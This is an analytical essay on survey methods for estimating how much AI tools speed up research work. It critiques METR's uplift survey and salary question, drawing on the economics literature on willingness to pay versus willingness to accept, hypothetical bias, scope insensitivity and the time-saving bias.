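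METR's main results change little under stricter or looser filters, except for the median speed answer, which is close to a boundary and can shift when a few responses are removed. Very strict filters also raise the March 2027 forecast somewhat. This may be because METR gave points to anyone whose uplift estimate fell from one date to the next, so a strict filter tends to remove people who expected AI to become less useful.

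Correlations cannot reveal an error that all the answers share. If every respondent doubled every answer, the correlations would be the same. Respondents could also have guessed that METR would compare their answers and adjusted one to fit another.

The same problem arises when an AI model makes the estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had a model estimate how long merged pull requests would have taken a human to write without AI. Letting the model reason for longer changed the median estimate by only 10.1% across 20 pull requests. The estimates were stable but could all have been too high. When METR compared its own AI judge with 34 human estimates, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and longer in most cases. The human estimates were guesses too, so this comparison could not establish the true times.

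Surveys are more useful alongside other evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that when METR assessed Anthropic later that year, it combined employee surveys with internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees.

### The highest answers

Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR looked at each of them in detail.

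- Two had public work that METR could inspect. METR was confident that both had overstated their gains, because it could see no sign of work that was enormously more valuable.
- Two made claims about what their AI agents could do that METR found hard to believe.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this person's speed or output had risen more than the value of their work.
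- Two had not given enough information to judge.

Public work provides the strongest evidence, although some valuable work never becomes public. The two cases of disbelief depend on METR's sense of what agents can do, and METR acknowledges that this kind of review leaves a lot of room for bias.

Seven people out of 349 have almost no effect on a median. The review matters only if their mistakes are typical, and it can't show that, because METR picked the highest answers. Even if respondents were right on average, with each answer up to two or three times too high or too low, the highest answers would be mostly overestimates, because people who happened to err upwards would end up at the top. A fairer check would review a random sample of answers, including some from people who reported no gain.

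METR thinks the survey's high medians could be correct, but that respondents might give lower answers if they considered the question for longer. A researcher could test this by asking some respondents to list last month's main results before estimating, then checking whether their answers are lower than those of the other respondents.

### Why METR's own staff reported the least

Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reported larger gains in value. AI may help these people more, or people who already believe in it may use it more. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, and METR suggests four possible reasons:

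- They know that people overestimated AI's benefits in METR's earlier trial, so they lower their answers and end up closer to the truth.
- They know about the trial and lower their answers too far.
- They do different kinds of work from other respondents.
- They have less freedom to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff are closer to the truth. But it is not a neutral judge, and the survey provides little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

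Differing response rates may also explain why METR's staff reported lower gains than outsiders did. Staff were far more likely to take part than the people METR emailed, so their answers probably include some from people with little to say about AI. If outsiders who gain a lot from AI were more willing to respond than those who gain little, staff would report lower gains on average even if everyone answered accurately.

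To separate some of these explanations, a surveyor could tell a random half of the respondents about the earlier trial before asking about uplift. If that half gave lower answers than the other, knowledge of the trial would explain at least part of the difference between METR and everyone else. The surveyor would still have to time people's work to find out whether the lower answers were more accurate.

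### Choosing the tasks and the tools

METR's question to several of its technical staff shows that a short wording can leave much open to interpretation. At the end of the day or the start of the next, staff considered all the work they had done with Claude Code and answered, "how many times faster did you complete them with claude code than without?"

This question covers a clear period, a day, which is short enough to remember. But it covers only the work people did with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who works 4x faster during four hours of coding, but no faster during four hours of meetings, has an uplift of only 2.5x for the whole day. An analyst who wants a figure for the whole job has to ask about all of the work, including meetings.

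"Without" is also ambiguous. People who lost Claude Code could switch to another coding agent and lose little. If a survey asks about two similar tools separately, people could report a loss close to zero for each, even though losing both would slow their work severely. To measure the uplift from AI as a whole, researchers have to ask about losing all AI tools at once and list them. Otherwise some respondents will imagine losing only their chatbot, while others will also imagine losing code completion and the AI summaries in their search results. Redwood Research's definition of serial labour acceleration uses another clear baseline, in which people keep the AI systems of 2020.

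Respondents also need to know how long they should imagine having been without the tools. Someone who lost them this morning would be slower than someone who had never stopped writing code by hand. They need to know whether their colleagues have lost the tools too, because a colleague who still has a coding agent can help them a lot.

### Choosing the period and defining the time

People remember a day's work more easily than a month's, but a single day may be unrepresentative. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company survey that used two periods. For each AI tool, employees reported what they had used it for in the past working week and how many hours it had saved, giving a negative number if it had slowed them down. They also reported whether the tool had enabled any work in the past *month* that they would not otherwise have done. The longer period suits this question because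 a new kind of project may not come up every week. An analyst can use the answers to tell when some of the hours saved are on work that nobody would have done by hand, though the answers do not measure value.

People also need to know which hours to count. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes with AI and finished it, including the review, in two days instead of two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the speed-up is 240x counting only the drafting and 5x counting all the work up to the finished document.

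A survey also needs a rule for failed attempts. When METR had an AI model estimate how long its staff's work would have taken by hand, it told the model to leave out failed tasks, abandoned requests, time spent setting up agents and time spent fixing simple bugs the agent had introduced. None of this work would have existed without AI. The hours people spent on it still belong in the time *with* AI, because using the tools required them. The model also estimated how long the work would take an experienced engineer in general, but people usually do work they specialise in and are faster at it. A survey should therefore ask how long the work would have taken "you".

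It may be worth having people record their time with AI instead of estimating it afterwards. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved them 7.5. They were nearly right about how long the tasks would take without AI, but they expected to need 43.3 seconds with it and needed 86.2. AI research tasks are much longer, so the pattern may not hold for them. Still, of the two times in the uplift ratio, the time with AI is the one people can measure, so there is little reason to guess it.

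### Asking for value

For some work, no number of hours would be a true answer to the speed question. A researcher who cannot write web code, for example, might never have finished a website without AI. The researcher can still answer the months question by thinking of other work that would have been just as useful.

Value is harder to think about than time, a drawback METR acknowledges. Respondents also differed on which value question they found most intuitive, but the results were broadly similar when METR used only each person's answer to their preferred question. A surveyor with limited room therefore probably loses little by asking only one value question, and many of METR's participants complained that its survey was too long.

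The introduction to the survey should not hint at the answer the organisation expects. METR recommended neutral wording in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* after finding a staff survey question about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

A question that follows this advice might read:

> Think about all the work you did last month, including meetings and anything you did without AI. Now suppose you had no chatbots, coding agents or AI code completion, but your colleagues still had their tools. Assume you were used to working that way and were free to choose different tasks. How many months would you have needed to produce work your team would find equally valuable?

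An answer of one means AI made no difference, and an answer below one means it hindered the work. A surveyor can then ask how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. As METR showed, the speed figure should normally be at least as high as the value figure. If it is lower, the respondent has probably misunderstood one of the questions, and the surveyor can follow up.

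## Asking what trade would make up for losing AI

Few people asked an indifference question can immediately say what would make up for losing AI, but most can accept or reject a particular trade. Suppose a research director would rather keep the company's AI tools than have everyone work 1.2 or even 1.5 times as fast without them, but would give up the tools if everyone worked twice as fast. The director's point of indifference lies between 1.5 and 2, and asking about 1.7 next would narrow it down.

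### Staff, computing power or money

The director's answers give an estimate of serial labour acceleration, and repeating the steps with headcount would give one of parallel labour acceleration. Both versions suit people who know how the whole company works. An engineer knows how much AI helps with code, but may not know how long other teams spend waiting for experiments. Redwood Research guessed 1.55x for Anthropic as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering alone, so someone who thinks only of engineering would give too high an answer for the company. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish the views of key individuals, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, on a precisely defined quantity.

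The answer also depends on the terms of the trade. In Redwood Research's version, respondents consider only productivity, not safety, and assume that the faster staff do not burn out. Without those conditions, a director who worries about exhausted employees might turn down a trade that would make the company more productive.

Nobody has ever run a company whose staff suddenly worked twice as fast, but research leaders do divide budgets between people and chips, so they may find it easier to say how much extra computing power would make up for losing AI. In Redwood Research's rough model, algorithmic progress depends on staff speed to the power of 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power of 0.45. A serial labour acceleration of 1.55x would then be worth 1.55^(0.55/0.45) = 1.7 times the compute. But Redwood Research also finds powers of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order,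 so the same acceleration could be worth anything from 1.2 to 2.8 times the compute. This makes an answer in compute hard to convert into staff speed. The surveyor also has to say what happens to the chips that run the company's AI assistants, because a company without assistants could use them for experiments.

Money is the most familiar thing to trade, and researchers can ask either workers or employers how much of it would make up for losing AI. Economists have asked such questions for decades using contingent valuation, which estimates the value of something without a market price by asking people about hypothetical payments. They have found several ways the answers go wrong.

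### METR's question about salary

METR's 2026 survey of technical workers asked how much of their salary they would sacrifice to keep AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29%. METR had reasoned that if AI roughly doubles the value of people's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. It considers the 29% weak evidence that the average answers in its survey were broadly consistent.

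METR describes the question in two incompatible ways. It calls the item "willingness-to-accept", which means the smallest payment for which respondents would give up AI. But it reports the result as what respondents would sacrifice to keep access, and mentions people who would pay more than their whole wage, which is willingness to pay. "Willingness-to-accept" probably fits the question better. METR's data checks flagged answers of at least five times and at least 20 times the respondent's salary, amounts that anyone could demand but hardly anyone could pay. METR also suggests improving the question by actually taking away people's access, as a trade for compensation would.

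The percentages depend on salaries that METR did not know. It had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base pay from their employer and location, and checked only some of the estimates. Suppose someone who earns $200,000 a year wants $3,625 for a month without AI. If the model estimates their salary at $150,000, the answer works out to 29% of a month's pay instead of the correct 22%. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, so the percentages would be too high for anyone who receives a lot of either.

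Converting the 29% into an uplift requires an assumption about what a salary represents. At 29%, someone who earns $10,000 a month values a month of AI at $2,900.

- If $10,000 is the value of their work with AI, the work would be worth $7,100 without it. The uplift is 10,000 / 7,100 = 1.41x.
- If $10,000 is the value of their work without AI, the work is worth $12,900 with it. The uplift is 12,900 / 10,000 = 1.29x.

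METR's other value questions had medians of 1.4x to 2x. Respondents with those uplifts should have answered between 29% and 50% on the first assumption, and between 40% and 100% on the second. The salary answer therefore matches the lowest of the medians on the first assumption and is below all of them on the second. Some individual answers make no sense as measures of output on the first assumption. If a respondent values AI at 120% of salary, their uplift is 2.2x on the second assumption, but their work without AI would have negative value on the first.

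Averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. A median of 29% could come from a group in which nearly everyone answered about 29%, or from one in which half answered 5% and half answered 100%. The data were closer to the second case than METR expected.

### Who keeps the gain

Both conversions fail if the employer keeps the extra value AI adds. Suppose an engineer paid $12,000 a month produces work worth $30,000 to the company with AI and $20,000 without it, an uplift of 1.5x. AI is then worth $10,000 a month to the company, or 83% of the engineer's salary. But if the engineer's pay is the same either way, losing AI costs them no money, and they might pay only a little to keep it and avoid some tedious work. A founder with the same uplift who keeps all the profits would pay up to the full $10,000.

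METR considers this the main flaw in asking workers what they would pay. Its respondents included employees, academics and founders, who keep very different shares of what they produce, and this may account for some of the variance. Comparing founders' answers with those of employees who report similar uplifts would be a simple test.

For employees, the flaw usually makes the uplift look too small, but it can also make it look too large. An employee who expects to lose their job if they fall behind colleagues with AI might pay more for the tools than they add to the employee's work. People may also pay because they enjoy using AI, or to avoid relearning how to write code by hand.

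Surveyors can ask about losing the tools without mentioning money. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025) found that tech workers expected only modest falls in productivity if they could no longer use large language models. Half of them used the models for two hours a week or less, so the result is weak evidence about researchers who work with coding agents all day. But an expected fall in productivity is a direct estimate of what the surveyor wants to measure, regardless of who benefits from the gain.

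### Paying and accepting

People demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even though the two amounts ought to be nearly the same unless they are large enough to change how rich the person is.

In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990, *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*) gave coffee mugs to a random half of a group of students, and both halves then marked the prices at which they would trade. In one version, the researchers drew the price at random afterwards, so nobody could gain by bluffing. In two others, they added a third group of "choosers", who did not own a mug and picked either a mug or cash at each price.

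| Role | What the median price means | 59 students, random price | 77 students | 117 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Least they would accept for their mug | $5.75 | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | Cash they found as good as a mug | – | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | Most they would pay for a mug | $2.25 | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or money. The sellers wanted about twice as much because they already thought of the mug as theirs. Economists call this the endowment effect. A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, which covers 607 estimates from 150 articles, puts the average weight of a loss at 1.955 times that of a gain.

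Someone who uses AI every day is in the seller's position. If the endowment effect applies, they will ask for more compensation than the tools' contribution to their work justifies, and the uplift estimate will be too high. This is an inference from experiments with mugs, but a surveyor could test it by making some respondents choosers: "You are about to start a new job. You can have AI tools, or work without them for a higher salary. How much higher would it have to be?" If these respondents named smaller sums than people who had to give up their present tools, the endowment effect would be part of the reason for the difference.

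Questions about staff speed may have the same problem, because the director in the first example also has AI and has to give it up. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler cite a separate experiment that found the effect when people swapped one good for another, with no money involved. A neutral version would describe two companies, one with AI and one with faster staff, and ask which is more productive.

The same researchers also ran markets in tokens that participants could exchange for a fixed sum of money. The gap disappeared in these markets because people valued the tokens only for the money they would bring. A manager who sees AI tools purely as a way to get work done may treat them more like tokens than mugs, which is a reason to ask employers questions about money.

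### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of the gap. On average, people demanded 7.17 times as much as they would pay, but a few very large ratios raised this figure, and the median ratio was 2.60. The ratio was larger for things less like what people usually buy and sell. It averaged 2.1 for lotteries with money prizes, about 2.9 for ordinary private goods such as mugs and pens, and about 10 for public goods and for health and safety.

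*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods and found that it also shrinks when people have experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. AI tools are ordinary in that anyone can buy a subscription. But few people have ever sold a month of access, and employees whose company pays for the tools may never have bought one either.

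The economist Michael Hanemann explained part of the gap without loss aversion. If a good has close substitutes, someone who loses it can use the compensation to replace it, so the compensation need not be much more than the price. If it has none, no ordinary sum may be enough. On this account, the gap should be small for losing one coding agent and much larger for losing all AI. The choice between asking what people would pay and what they would accept therefore matters most in questions about losing all AI, which are the ones that measure the whole uplift.

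If METR's respondents were stating what they would accept, and the ratio of 2.9 for ordinary goods applied to them, they would have paid only about 10% of salary, which implies an uplift of 1.1x instead of 1.3x or 1.4x. This rough calculation is a reason to report which question a survey asked, but not to adjust the survey's results, because no study has established the ratio for AI tools at work.

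An analyst also can't correct each person's answer by dividing it by an average ratio. Two studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review found correlations of only 0.35 and 0.24 between what individuals would pay and what they would accept. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) examined the same question by surveying 3,000 US adults with real money at stake. With correlations this low, the people who demand the most to give AI up are often not those who would pay the most to keep it.

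### Whether the gap is a misunderstanding

Some economists think the gap comes from participants' confusion about the experiments. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) trained participants extensively in the pricing procedure before asking what they would pay or accept. With this and other controls, sellers did not demand significantly more than buyers would pay.

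Later tests of the result have been mixed. In the version of their comment subtitled *A reassessment*, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed with new data that the gap was absent for mugs, but they found a significant gap for lotteries using the same procedures. The original study's lottery data had also shown a gap, but the published paper omitted those data. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) failed to reproduce the mug result in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. They found a gap even among participants who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds.

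Training is therefore worth including in an uplift survey, but it may not remove the gap. Most staff surveys have no training. Someone who spends half a minute on a question about giving up AI, between two unrelated questions, has had much less help than the participants in any of these experiments.

### When no money changes hands

People offer more when the money is hypothetical than when it is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) covered 28 studies, with 83 comparisons between what people said they would pay and what they or others paid in a real transaction. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, again raised by a few very large values. An earlier review by List and Gallet estimated that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three.

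METR's question was hypothetical, so this bias would inflate the uplift estimate. If respondents stated what they would pay and overstated it by the median ratio, correcting for that would lower the 29% to about 21% and the uplift to 1.21x or 1.27x, depending on what salary represents. Correcting by the mean ratio instead would lower the 29% to 11% and the uplift to about 1.1x.

If respondents stated what they would accept, the size of the bias is unknown. Murphy and colleagues left out studies of willingness to accept because there were too few. List and Gallet had concluded that the bias was worse for accepting than for paying, but when Murphy and colleagues removed two extreme values from a single study, the difference was no longer statistically significant. None of this evidence concerns workers and their tools, so applying it to uplift is again an inference.

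Some behavioural evidence suggests that the attachment to AI is real. In an experiment that paid $50 an hour, a growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half of their work without AI. This shows a strong preference for working with AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

### When the amount doesn't matter

A good estimate should change when the thing people are valuing changes. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The average answers were similar. Respondents may have been expressing how they felt about birds dying by naming a sum that seemed respectable.

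An uplift survey could fail in the same way. Suppose someone who earns $10,000 a month thinks of $3,000 as a serious amount and gives that answer whether they would lose AI for a week, a month or a year. That is about 130% of a week's pay, 30% of a month's and 2.5% of a year's, so the uplift would look huge if the survey asked about a week and negligible if it asked about a year. Insensitivity to scope can therefore bias estimates up or down, depending on the period in the question. Within one survey, it hides differences between people, since respondents with uplifts of 1.5x and 5x may both answer $3,000.

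METR asked only about one month, but a surveyor could easily test this by randomly assigning respondents different periods and checking whether the answers grow with the period. They need not grow in exact proportion, because people may want more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without AI for a year, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Generative AI Worth?* Another test is to ask some respondents about losing only coding agents and others about losing all AI tools. If both groups give the same answer, the answers probably don't measure output.

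### The dispute over contingent valuation

These problems became a legal matter in the United States after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required the government to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills, including damage to things nobody buys or sells. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), written to advise the agency responsible, concluded that contingent valuation could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point in court if the surveys met strict conditions. The panel preferred asking people what they would pay instead of what they would accept, because this gives lower figures. It also preferred to put the question as a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, and wanted surveyors to show that answers responded to the scope of the damage.

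The economist Jerry Hausman returned to the argument in 2012 and called contingent valuation "hopeless", according to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. He objected to its hypothetical bias, its insensitivity to scope and the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they say they would accept to give it up. He thought respondents "invent their answers on the fly", and that no number was better than one produced by this method. In the same year, Richard Carson, another economist, defended the method as a practical alternative when prices are not available.

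For AI uplift, each side has a point. Respondents use the tools every day, so they know far more about them than most people know about migratory birds, and a worker who says AI is worth a lot to them is unlikely to have made that up. But the surveyor wants to know what AI adds to research output, and respondents may never have thought about that in dollars. Hausman's preference for no number is also less persuasive here, because other estimates of uplift exist, including measured ones. Money questions are useful for checking those estimates but can't adequately replace them.

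### What people want for giving up chatbots

Researchers have used similar questions to value free digital goods, such as search engines and social media. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to AI. In March 2026, they asked US adults who used generative AI whether they would give it up for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each sum to estimate how much the whole group would demand.

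The median was about $11 a month and the mean was $124.50. The mean is much higher because a minority valued AI very highly. It also depends on the researchers' highest offer, which was $500. About 12% refused that offer, but the calculation counts them as if they would have accepted it. If they had all held out for $5,000, the mean would have been about $660 and the median would not have changed.

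A company that wants to know the total value of AI to its staff needs the mean, because a few people may account for most of the gain. But a few careless or exaggerated answers can badly distort the mean. The sums in the question also have to go high enough to include nearly everyone's limit, which for well-paid researchers would mean thousands of dollars.

The median valuation was only about $9 a month higher for people who used AI in their jobs than for similar people who did not. By comparison, METR's 29% would be $2,900 a month for someone earning $10,000 a month. METR's respondents and the US sample are very different groups, and the typical person in the US sample thought AI supported about 10% of their work. Still, the small premium for work use would be expected if employers keep most of the gain.

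The wording may also have lowered the answers. The paper's main text refers to giving up "all AI tools", but the questionnaire's wording is "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot", which someone could take to mean just one. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, so many of them would lose very little by giving up one. The researchers could test this by showing each version to a random half of a new sample.

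Valuations of this kind also may not follow the tools' capabilities. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which continues the measurements online, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026. The total value to US users still rose because more people were using AI. AI tools could become much more useful for research while the typical user would ask for no more money to give them up.

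With the yes-or-no format, respondents only have to judge one offer and have no obvious way to bluff. But each answer provides very little information, so the format needs many respondents. The March survey had 1,908 usable responses, or about 270 for each sum. A poll the size of Anthropic's, with 130 respondents, would have fewer than 20 for each.

### Giving people a reason to answer honestly

Economists can attach real consequences to an answer so that it is in the respondent's interest to be truthful. They call this incentive-compatible elicitation, and the usual method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Suppose a developer would need at least $2,000 to give up AI for a month. The developer writes down a minimum, and the researcher then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the written minimum, the developer receives the offer and loses access for the month.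 Otherwise, the developer keeps access and receives no money.

The developer cannot gain by misstating the minimum, because it decides only whether the trade happens, and the random draw sets the price. Overstating it as $3,000 would rule out an offer of $2,500 that was worth taking, and understating it as $1,000 could force the developer to give up the tools for $1,500, which is too little.

Researchers already use this method for AI tools, though mostly to find out what people would pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost got access at that price. The procedure is not obvious at first, so the instructions explained why it was in participants' interest to bid honestly and required them to work out what two imaginary bidders would pay.

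In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. Someone who bids $0.25 and cares only about the money must think they have at least an even chance of success. We can infer this belief from the bid because participants keep the whole reward. A similar design could avoid the problem of employers keeping the gain. If a freelance programmer earns a fixed fee for each task and would want 1.5 times the fee to do it without AI, the programmer probably expects it to take about 1.5 times as long. This would measure only speed, though, because the task is fixed.

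Real stakes do not remove every bias. The mug experiment with a random price used this mechanism, and sellers still wanted more than twice what buyers would pay. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps in studies with incentive-compatible methods, but Tuncel and Hammitt, who had more recent studies to draw on, found smaller ones.

An honest answer can also be wrong. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that the mechanism can produce poor estimates when people must make an effort to learn what a product is worth to them, because it rewards them for reporting their current belief, which may be a guess. If the developers who misjudged AI's effect in METR's early-2025 trial had been offered real money to give it up, they might have honestly demanded a large sum.

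### Three repairs

METR would make three changes if it asked the salary question again. The first is to give respondents a small chance of actually losing AI access for a month, so that their answers have consequences. If each of METR's 349 respondents had a one-in-50 chance of a real offer, about seven would get one, but everyone would have a reason to answer carefully. This deals with hypothetical bias, but not with the endowment effect or gains that go to the employer.

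Participants may also value AI differently after the month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and afterwards they valued it less. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, or they may have lost the habit. Asking about AI again at the end of the month would show whether participants' first answers were also too high.

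An experiment that takes away people's AI tools would be hard to run. The employer would have to agree to lose some output, and the people who depend most on AI might refuse to take part, which would make the average too low. If one person lost their tools, their colleagues would still have theirs, so the result would not show what happens if a whole company loses AI. No experimenter can offer a company staff who work twice as fast, so the staff-speed question will always be hypothetical.

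METR's second repair is to ask employers how much they would need, because they receive most of the value. A question for a manager might read:

> Suppose every team in the company had to work without chatbots, coding agents or AI code completion for the next year. You have had time to prepare and to hire. What is the smallest budget increase, to spend on anything except AI, that would let your team deliver equally valuable work?

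A manager who wants a 40% larger budget to make up for losing AI is giving a figure of 1.4x in spending. Most of the extra money would go on staff, so the answer is closer to parallel labour acceleration than to serial. Greenblatt and Lifland adjusted for moderate growth in headcount by raising the multiplier to the power of 0.7, which would make 1.4x equivalent to staff who work about 1.27 times as fast. Managers have their own biases. Those at an AI company may want to believe in the product they sell, and those who do little technical work may rely on what their staff tell them. An employer's current spending on AI tools provides a rough check, because a sensible employer would not pay more for them than it thinks they are worth.

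The third repair is to ask the same question about other work tools. METR mentions the internet and respondents' calendar systems. Nguyen already surveys consumers in a similar way, asking what they would want in exchange for giving up AI and for giving up everyday products such as coffee. If people exaggerate about everything to the same degree, the comparison between AI and the internet is still sound.

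The answers do not have to add up to 100% of salary. A programmer who could do nothing without a laptop or without the internet can reasonably put each at 100%. The answer for the calendar is more informative, because a calendar is useful but easy to replace with another one. If respondents also want 29% of their salary to give up their calendar for a month, we can infer very little about their output from the 29% for AI.

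## Choosing the answer scale, the question order and the respondents

A researcher who finishes a ten-hour job in two hours with AI can describe the gain as 80% less time, a 400% increase in speed, or a 5x uplift. All three are correct, and survey designers use all of them.

### Three scales for the same gain

If the uplift is *m*, the percentage gain is (*m* − 1) × 100 and the percentage of time saved is (1 − 1/*m*) × 100.

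| Uplift | Percentage gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83x | −17% | −20% |
| 1.25x | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5x | 50% | 33% |
| 2x | 100% | 50% |
| 2.52x | 152% | 60% |
| 5x | 400% | 80% |
| 10x | 900% | 90% |
| 20x | 1,900% | 95% |

The top row matches the developers in METR's early-2025 trial, who took about 20% longer with AI, so their output per hour fell by about 17%, not 20%.

A reader can easily mistake a gain of 152% for 1.5x by forgetting to add the original 100%. The phrase "50% speed-up" is worse, because it could mean 50% more output in the same time (1.5x) or the same output in half the time (2x). Someone who now does a task in half the time could answer the "percentage speed-up" question from Chan and colleagues with 50 or 100, and the analyst couldn't tell which scale they meant.

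Rounding distorts estimates differently on each scale. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied how people in a large US survey state the percentage chance of future events. Most answers were multiples of five or ten, and they could see from each person's answers to many questions that some people round much more coarsely than others. If a respondent saves 93% of the time on a task, the uplift is about 14x, but rounding to 90% or 95% gives 10x or 20x. Rounding multipliers to whole numbers instead distorts small uplifts.

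Asking for two amounts of time and calculating the uplift from them avoids most of this. People round hours too, but they all understand an hour to mean the same thing.

### How five answers produce four headlines

Suppose five engineers report the following uplifts.

| Engineer | Uplift | Time with AI, as a share of time without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1x | 100% |
| B | 1.25x | 80% |
| C | 2x | 50% |
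| D | 4x | 25% |
| E | 10x | 10% |

An analyst could summarise them in at least four ways. The last column shows what happens if E answers 100x instead.

| Method | Result | Result if E answers 100x |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the uplifts | 3.65x | 21.65x |
| Geometric mean of the uplifts | 2.51x | 3.98x |
| Median uplift | 2x | 2x |
| Mean of the time shares, converted to an uplift | 1.89x | 1.95x |

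The mean uplift is 3.65x, but the mean time share of 53% implies an uplift of only 1.89x (1 / 0.53). The two methods give weight to different people. E contributes 10 of the 18.25 points in the sum of the uplifts, but only 0.1 of the 2.65 in the sum of the time shares, where A has the most influence. Averaging the uplifts always gives the higher figure unless everyone gives the same answer.

The right choice between the two depends on the quantity the analyst wants. If each engineer now works 40 hours a week and the uplifts describe that week's work, the work the group does in 200 hours would have taken 40 × 18.25 = 730 hours without AI, so the group's uplift on new tasks is 3.65x. If the uplifts instead describe a 40-hour week from before AI, the work that took the group 200 hours then would take 40 × 2.65 = 106 hours with today's tools, so the group's uplift on old tasks is 1.89x.

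The same rule applies to one person's tasks, so surveys that ask about each task category separately also need to record how much time the person spends on each, and whether those times are from a current week or one before AI.

A geometric mean multiplies the five answers together and takes the fifth root. Unlike the ordinary mean, it gives consistent results on both scales. The geometric mean of the time shares is 39.8%, and 1 / 0.398 = 2.51, which is the geometric mean on the other scale. METR (2026) suggests that a reason to use the geometric mean for uplift surveys is that people's errors may be multiplicative. If respondents are as likely to answer twice the true figure as half of it, those errors cancel in a geometric mean but push an ordinary mean upwards. The geometric mean cannot be used if someone says they would have produced nothing without AI, since that implies an infinite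 uplift.

The median is the safest choice when a few answers may be careless, as E's 100x shows. But it also wouldn't reflect E's output if E really did produce ten times as much, and a company can't multiply a median by its headcount to find its total gain. METR points out that nobody knows how to get from individual answers to the effect on AI progress, so no average is obviously the right one. If a surveyor publishes every answer, with names removed, readers can calculate whichever average they need.

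### People misjudge speed and time

Converting between speed and time is hard without a calculator. Suppose a factory has two production lines that must each make 1,200 units. For the same money, it can raise line A from 30 to 40 units per hour of labour, or line B from 70 to 110. Improving line A saves 10 hours of labour (from 40 to 30), while improving line B saves only 6.2 (from 17.1 to 10.9). Yet most people think that improving line B saves more.

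*Biased decisions concerning productivity increase options* (Svenson, 2011) uses problems of this kind to show that people choose the wrong productivity improvement. *Decisions among time saving options* (Svenson, 2008) had earlier named this error the time-saving bias and shown it in decisions about road traffic and health care. People overestimate the time saved by speeding up something already fast, relative to the time saved by speeding up something slow.

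The errors can be large. Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, told 29 students that one production line had gone from 40 to 60 units per month of labour. They asked what rate a line making 80 units per month of labour would have to reach to save the same amount of labour. The correct answer is 240, but the students' average was 107. Across ten such problems, their answers were typically about 50% too high or too low. Twelve students said they had matched the ratios, which gives 120, and ten said they had matched the differences, which gives 100.

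*It is about time* (Fink and Pinchovski, 2020) found that professionals make the mistake too, in a study of software project managers' decisions about saving time by raising development speed. Including relevant information in the scenario reduced the bias, but the benefit disappeared in the next scenario, which lacked that information.

People estimate time savings more accurately when they see travel times as well as speeds. Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, randomly gave some drivers an ordinary speedometer and others one that also showed the minutes needed to cover ten miles. The drivers then estimated how much time they would save by speeding up. Most answers were wrong in both groups, but showing the minutes raised the share of correct answers from 24.2% to 42.5% when the starting speed was 20 miles per hour, and from 13.8% to 28.0% when it was 50.

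Peer and Gamliel took the idea from research on fuel economy by Richard Larrick and Jack Soll. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves about 119 gallons, more than the 107 saved by going from 28 to 40. Most people assume instead that each extra mile per gallon saves the same amount of fuel. Larrick and Soll asked people to choose which of a town's vehicles to replace to save fuel. The better choice was made by 25% of those who saw only miles per gallon and 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

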